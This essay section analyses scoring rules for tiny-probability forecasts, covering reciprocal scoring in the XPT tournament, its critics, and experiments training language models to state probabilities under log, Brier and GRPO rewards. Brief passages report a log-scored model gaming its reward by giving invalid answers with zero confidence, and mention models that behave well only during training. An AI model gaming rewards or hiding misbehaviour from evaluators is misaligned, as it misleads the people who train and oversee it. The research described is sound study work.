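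If everyone makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. Karger and colleagues support the method with a model in which a forecaster loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, θ, and π(f − m)² for missing the other forecasters' average, m. Here f is the forecaster's report, α measures how much they care about the truth for its own sake, and π measures the size of the prize. The model assumes that everyone's information is right on average, so aiming for m is also a good way to aim for θ.

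Now suppose everyone else's estimate is too low by the same amount, b, and one forecaster notices. To minimize the combined loss, that forecaster should report

f = θ − b × π/(α + π)

If the prize matters nine times as much to forecasters as the truth, they will move nine-tenths of the way to the shared error, and a larger prize will move them even closer to it.

Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has little reason to expect this kind of bias from people with strong records, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But those records come mostly from ordinary events, so they can't rule out a tenfold error that everyone makes at probabilities of 1 in 1,000.

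Private information raises a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has read an obscure article may ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help much less with a danger known only to a few people inside one company.

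The XPT may have reduced the pressure to conform by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what experts and superforecasters would forecast. Hadshar describes the reciprocal score as depending on the predictions about others. Participants could therefore state an unusual belief without hurting their score, but they also had no direct financial reason to make that belief accurate.

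Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts. Hadshar warns that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, so the scores may not show that the least worried participants understood the debate best.

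The scoring could also produce this pattern. If the organisers use squared distance in percentage points, as the 2021 paper proposes, then someone who predicts a median of 3.8% when the actual median is 0.38% gets a penalty 100 times as large as someone who predicts 0.038%. People who are worried about AI probably expect others to be more worried too. Low estimates of risk would then accompany high reciprocal scores even if nobody understood the risk better. Measuring the distance between the logarithms of the predicted and actual medians would remove this advantage.

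Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*) that the people most concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The most concerned participants gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them soon.

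The format may also help explain why so few people changed their minds. In comments on the tournament's announcement, one participant said replies usually took more than a week, and another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These remarks can't establish the cause, but they make it harder to blame biased reasoning alone.

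### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

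The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
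| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the last question alone, the experts beat the superforecasters by 1.32 log points. That is about 50 times the lead the superforecasters would gain on the AI extinction question if humanity survives to 2100. Questions like these can therefore separate forecasters quickly, but they are the near-miss type discussed earlier. Someone can be right that AI will improve quickly but wrong about whether it will kill everyone. The four results also share a cause, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

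The individual forecasters didn't beat an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, where the lowest forecast always scores best. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm.

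The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. So far it hasn't helped, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

### Does skill carry over to rare catastrophes?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a track record could ever justify a probability of AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar events, a reliable theory or a record of good judgment. They think AI extinction has no similar events to learn from and no reliable theory. To show why a good record isn't enough, they imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within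 a year. They argue that nobody should believe this forecast, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting an alien landing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scores can't detect people who overestimate very small risks. In their example, forecaster F always reports the true probability, and forecaster G does the same except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better under the log score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

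These numbers are this large only if F and G answer different questions. One of them may then get easier questions or luckier outcomes, and the effect of this luck is much larger than the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%. F's expected lead then reaches two standard deviations after about 160,000 questions under the log score and 120,000 under the Brier score. Their scores differ on only 1 in 100 of those questions, so about 1,600 and 1,200 would be enough if every event had a probability below 1%.

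Larger overestimates are even easier to detect. If a thousand independent events each have a 1 in a million chance, a forecaster who says 1% for each will lose points on almost every question. If none of the first 500 events happens, the evidence favours 1 in a million over 1% by about 150 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that scores give little help in judging forecasts of AI extinction, but mainly because nobody can find 500 comparable questions.

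They also say that unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range, because the log score gives an infinite penalty for wrongly reporting zero. But the best report is the average of the possible probabilities, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely should report about 1 in 200. That is the correct number for calculating the expected loss, even though it may look biased towards the high end.

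Their objection to reciprocal scoring is stronger. The method works only if more research brings people closer to the truth, and if forecasters have no easier way to predict one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research reveals much about AI extinction. And now that the XPT has published its medians, participants in a future tournament could start from those numbers and adjust them slightly. The forecasts might then agree more closely without becoming more accurate.

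*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, by contrast, calls the XPT's forecasts the best that anyone can feasibly produce, at least for biological catastrophes, and argues that critics have to show why they shouldn't be the default. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to use high estimates to justify restricting AI development. One reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently say that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. That seems right, because a government that leaves AI alone is also acting on a judgment about the danger. The scores can't determine who should bear the burden of proof.

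The tournament's designers, Karger and colleagues, made more modest claims in their 2022 proposal. They recommend treating measures such as reciprocal scores "warily, as imperfect proxies", and trusting them only if they reduce noise or bias, or predict real outcomes. They expect most of the benefit to come from people who update short-range forecasts quickly, and argue that even planning one to five years ahead could save many lives. Narayanan and Kapoor also see value in forecasting AI milestones. They would trust forecasting specialists over subject experts, but the 2025 results give little support for this, especially on questions about AI.

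### Other ways to ask about small probabilities

The wording of a question can matter far more than the scoring rule. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. By comparison, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by only a factor of eight.

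A Forecasting Research Institute employee, replying to a comment about this result, thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected because many experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters were used to probabilities. The commenter answered that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the format changed experts' answers by even a factor of 100, that would matter more than anything the tournament found about who was more worried. A direct test would randomly assign experts to the two formats.

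Karger and colleagues (2022) also recommend practice in simulated worlds, where people can make many forecasts below 1% and see the results. A simulation can run thousands of times, so it can produce disasters that rarely happen in real life. This practice could teach people to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, but not which of the two applies to a real danger.

For some rare events, statistical extrapolation can replace much of this judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of asteroid risk because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to larger ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems, measuring how likely each query in a limited test set is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolating to the much worse queries that may appear once the system is widely used. In one test, the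 researchers forecast how often queries would exceed a danger level that fewer than one query in the test set was expected to reach. Their method's average error on a logarithmic scale was about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a simpler statistical model.

The researchers could check those forecasts because an AI system can answer a huge number of queries. The method suits a company that wants to know how often its system will give a dangerous answer. It helps much less with a catastrophe that can happen only once, or that would arise in a way unlike any of the test queries.

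## Experiments with language models trained on scoring rules

Most tournament forecasters see the outcomes of no more than a few hundred questions. A language model can answer 100,000 scored questions during training, so it has many more chances to learn from its mistakes. But training adjusts a model according to differences in score, and those differences are tiny for small probabilities.

Developers use scoring rules in training in two ways. If the model calculates the probability as a number, they can use gradient descent, which works out exactly how each parameter affects the score and adjusts the parameters accordingly. If the model writes the probability as text, such as "0.1%", they usually use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

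### Fitting a probability by gradient descent

A network that outputs a probability usually calculates the log-odds first, z = ln[q/(1 − q)], and then converts z to q. Training minimizes a loss, which is the score with its sign reversed. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as z rises, and each training step moves z in the opposite direction. Since q rises at the rate q(1 − q) as z rises, the gradients are

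log gradient = q − x

Brier gradient = 2(q − x) × q(1 − q)

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a model that reports 0.001, they come to the following.

| Rule | Gradient if the event happens | Gradient if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| Brier | −0.0020 | 0.0000020 |

If the event happens, the forecast was about as wrong as a forecast can be. The gradient of the log score then raises the log-odds with nearly its maximum strength, while the gradient of the Brier score is 500 times weaker. The difference comes from the factor q(1 − q) in the Brier gradient, which is tiny when q is near zero because even a large change in the log-odds then hardly changes the probability.

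Replacing x with the true probability p gives the average gradient. For a model that outputs 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001, it is −0.0009 under the log score and −0.00000018 under the Brier score. If each step raised the log-odds by the size of the average gradient at the model's current probability, the model would need about 2,200 steps to get from 0.0001 to 0.0005 under the log score, and about 5.1 million under the Brier score.

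Most developers train with optimizers that rescale each parameter's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. That would remove much of the difference if every question were about a rare event, but in an ordinary mix of questions, the common events set the scale. Under the log score, the average gradient for a forecast of 50% when the true probability is 60% is about 110 times as large as the one for the tenfold understatement. Under the Brier score, it is about 280,000 times as large.

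The equal-factor rule would make the average gradient for the same understatement much larger, about −9. But that average combines a gradient of 1 on nearly every question with a gradient of about −10,000 on the rare question where the disaster happens. Developers often cap gradients to keep training stable. If they capped the size of each question's gradient at 1, 999 questions would push the model's report down for every one that pushed it up by the same amount, and the model would learn to report zero.

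*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the log and Brier scores by using each to train classifiers to predict whether a language model's answers were right. The classifiers were judged by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into ten bins, compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the answers were right, and averages the gaps. On questions like those in training, the two rules did about equally well. On unfamiliar subjects, the log score did better after training on general questions (0.24 against 0.33), and the Brier score did better after training on mathematics (0.27 against 0.33). The model answered roughly half to three-quarters of the questions correctly, so this comparison provides little evidence about small probabilities.

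### Rewarding a probability the model writes

Reinforcement learning typically compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same question, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. On average, the strength of this adjustment is proportional to the difference between the answer's expected score and the group average, so the flat maximum weakens the incentive for models as it does for human forecasters. Suppose the correct probability is 0.001, and half of a model's answers are 0.001 and half are 0.0001. The correct answers beat the group average by an expected 0.0000004 under the Brier score and 0.0007 under the log score. Generating more answers about the same future event helps little, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

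*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score as the reward. An 8-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions, then wrote a whole number from 0 to 10 to rate its confidence in each answer. Training adjusted only the confidence and left the share of correct answers at 63%. Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023. The improvement partly carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to a test of common sense, where it stayed near 0.29.

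The model couldn't report a probability of 1 in 1,000 on this scale. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the program scored a confidence of 0 as though it were 0.001. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by writing 0 when its estimate is below about 2.2%, and 1 (meaning 10%) when its estimate is just above that. Even on a finer scale, this scoring would give every report below 1 in 1,000 the same reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues consider this effect minor, which is fair for trivia, but for catastrophes it would remove any incentive to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

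Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to improve both its answers and its stated confidence. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, plus the Brier score of the stated confidence. The training questions were about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and it answered almost as many questions correctly (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46, respectively.

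They had a good reason for choosing the Brier score over the log score. With the Brier score, a model that has a probability p of being right, and says so, has an expected total reward of p². This rises with p, so better answers earn more. With the log score, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between zero and about 65%. In that range, a model could earn more by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, for a reward of zero. Advisers who recommend predictable actions pose a similar problem.

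Damani and colleagues produced this behaviour in a toy task where models guessed the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34% of the time. On the paragraph questions, however, the model trained with the log score still answered sensibly, getting 59.5% correct with a calibration error of 0.07.

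Their proof suggests that a developer can keep the log score if the bonus for a correct answer is at least as large as the widest gap between the two scores any single report can receive. If the developer accepts only reports between 0.001 and 0.999, that gap is 6.9, so a bonus of 7 points is enough. But the expected penalty for understating a 1 in 1,000 probability tenfold is still only 0.0014 points, which is tiny compared with the bonus.

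The experiment closest to a forecasting tournament is Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the Brier score as the reward. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date and trained it on each question only once, in chronological order. Their largest training set had about 100,000 questions, mostly computer-generated. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored −0.190, which was better than OpenAI's o1 at −0.202 but much worse than the market prices at −0.151.

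| Training task | Reward | Calibration error of the original model | After training | Reports allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Log | 0.346 | 0.023 | Whole numbers from 0 to 10 |
| Questions about paragraphs | Correctness plus Brier | 0.53 | 0.03 | Any from 0 to 1 |
| Polymarket | Brier | 0.089 | 0.062 | Any from 0 to 1 |

These are real improvements, but calibration error is nearly useless for judging small probabilities. If a model reported 1 in 10,000 for each of a thousand 1-in-1,000 risks, every report would be ten times too low, yet the expected gap between forecast and frequency would be only 0.0009, far better than any result in the table.

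The questions also mostly involved moderate probabilities. In Turtel and colleagues' simulated betting, nearly all the profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%. When the market price was close to 0% or 100%, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a larger model to search for evidence before forecasting, leaves out every question with a market price below 10% or above 90%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on live questions as the answers arrive, and reports better forecasts after eight days. Both use the Brier score as the reward. None of these experiments uses a weighted or asymmetric reward, or tests whether a trained model can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

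### How dividing by the spread undoes a proper rule

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, adds a step that can ruin the incentive for honesty. After subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, it divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Dividing the rewards in a group by their spread doesn't change which answer did best, but it does change how much each outcome counts, because the spread depends on whether the event happened. A proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if each outcome counts in proportion to its probability.

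In an example group of eight answers about an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, four answers say 0.001 and four say 0.0001. The table shows how far the log scores of the correct answers (0.001) are above or below the group average.

| | No disaster | Disaster | Average over both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dividing | −0.00045 | 1.15 | 0.0007 |
| After dividing | −1 | 1 | −0.998 |

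Before the division, the correct answers score slightly worse on most questions, but their gain when the rare disaster occurs more than makes up for it. After the division, a disaster counts no more than any other outcome. Training pushes the model towards 0.0001 on 999 questions in 1,000, and equally hard towards 0.001 on the remaining one. Once most answers are 0.0001, any lower answer gets the same advantage, so the reports keep falling towards the lowest one allowed. Standardizing scores within each question had the same effect on human forecasters.

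A different scoring rule won't fix this. With only two different reports in a group, the division leaves nothing but their order, and the lower report always comes first if the event doesn't happen. The same is true when a group contains many different reports close to q. The spread of their rewards is proportional to (1 − q) × w(q) if the event happens and to q × w(q) if it doesn't, the same rates at which the score changes with the report, so the division cancels w(q) completely. A report one standard deviation above the group's average gets an average push of

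p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever the event is less likely than not, however carefully the developer chose the weight function.

Training programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In the example with eight answers, the average push would favour the correct report only if this constant were above 0.74 under the log score, or 0.0011 under the Brier score. A constant meant only to prevent division by zero is normally much smaller.

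In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, with a different true probability for each category. They trained a simple model to report a whole percentage from 1% to 99%, using the log score as the reward. Under GRPO, it learned to report 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%. When they removed GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within each group, the model's calibration error fell from 0.239 to 0.002. Two other common algorithms without this division did about as well.

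Bereket and Leskovec then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether switching down a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of predictions on the right side of 50% was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who checked only this accuracy would have missed the problem. Strong effects are rare for most of the cell traits in the original data, but they balanced the two outcomes for simplicity, so this experiment doesn't test rare events either.

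Bereket and Leskovec analysed the Brier score without training a model on it, but Turtel and colleagues did train one. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, the model trained with the division described the chance as "almost zero" and then reported 0.000. Extreme forecasts are warranted for some Polymarket questions, so the percentages alone don't prove overconfidence, but they fit the simulation well.

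Turtel and colleagues found that removing the division could cause other problems, including answers that switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so they added penalties for such text. Damani and colleagues also left out the division. Leaving it out restores the right incentive for the 1-in-1,000 event, but that incentive is still only the 0.0007 points in the table.

### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

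Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for rare outcomes by studying an event they can repeat at will, such as a model's own behaviour. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small language models would output a particular next token (a word or part of a word), given random inputs of a specified kind. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To measure these probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one appearance of most of these tokens.

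One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweights them to correct for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each appearance of that input counts for a thousandth as much. The other approach fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extends it to values too rare to appear in the sample. The best version splits each set of internal numbers into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 samples can supply up to about 4.3 billion combinations. This version beat simple sampling but not importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which can bias the estimates.

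Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is exactly the expected loss under the equal-factor rule. The rule's huge penalties after a disaster don't arise here, because Wu and Hilton knew p and didn't have to score against a single outcome.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* deals with more realistic behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. To extrapolate from their test queries, the researchers take the ten highest probabilities of producing the behaviour, transform them so that they should lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to the number expected in real use. Their forecasts of the probability for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with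 72% for a simpler statistical model.

Such forecasts can matter even if every query is very safe. If a million queries each have a 1 in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one such answer.

These methods estimate how often a model produces a given output when its inputs come from a given distribution. The chance of a real-world catastrophe also depends on what people ask the model, whether anyone acts on the answer, and whether other safeguards fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but an inventive attacker could violate that assumption. Wu and Hilton study single tokens, and acknowledge that the worrying behaviour probably involves long chains of output or interaction with the outside world. To detect a model that behaves well only during training, they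 suggest testing it on a range of inputs wide enough to include anything it might meet in use. The resulting probability would depend heavily on how the researchers chose that range.

Rare outputs with known probabilities could still help train forecasters. A developer could ask a language model to estimate those probabilities and reward it by Wu and Hilton's formula. The model would then lose 6.70 points every time it reported 1 in 10,000 for a 1-in-1,000 output, whereas under the log score it would lose an average of 0.0014 points. Dividing by the group's spread would no longer reverse the incentive, because the correct report would always get the highest reward. Like practice in simulated worlds, though, this wouldn't teach the model what probability to give a real danger.
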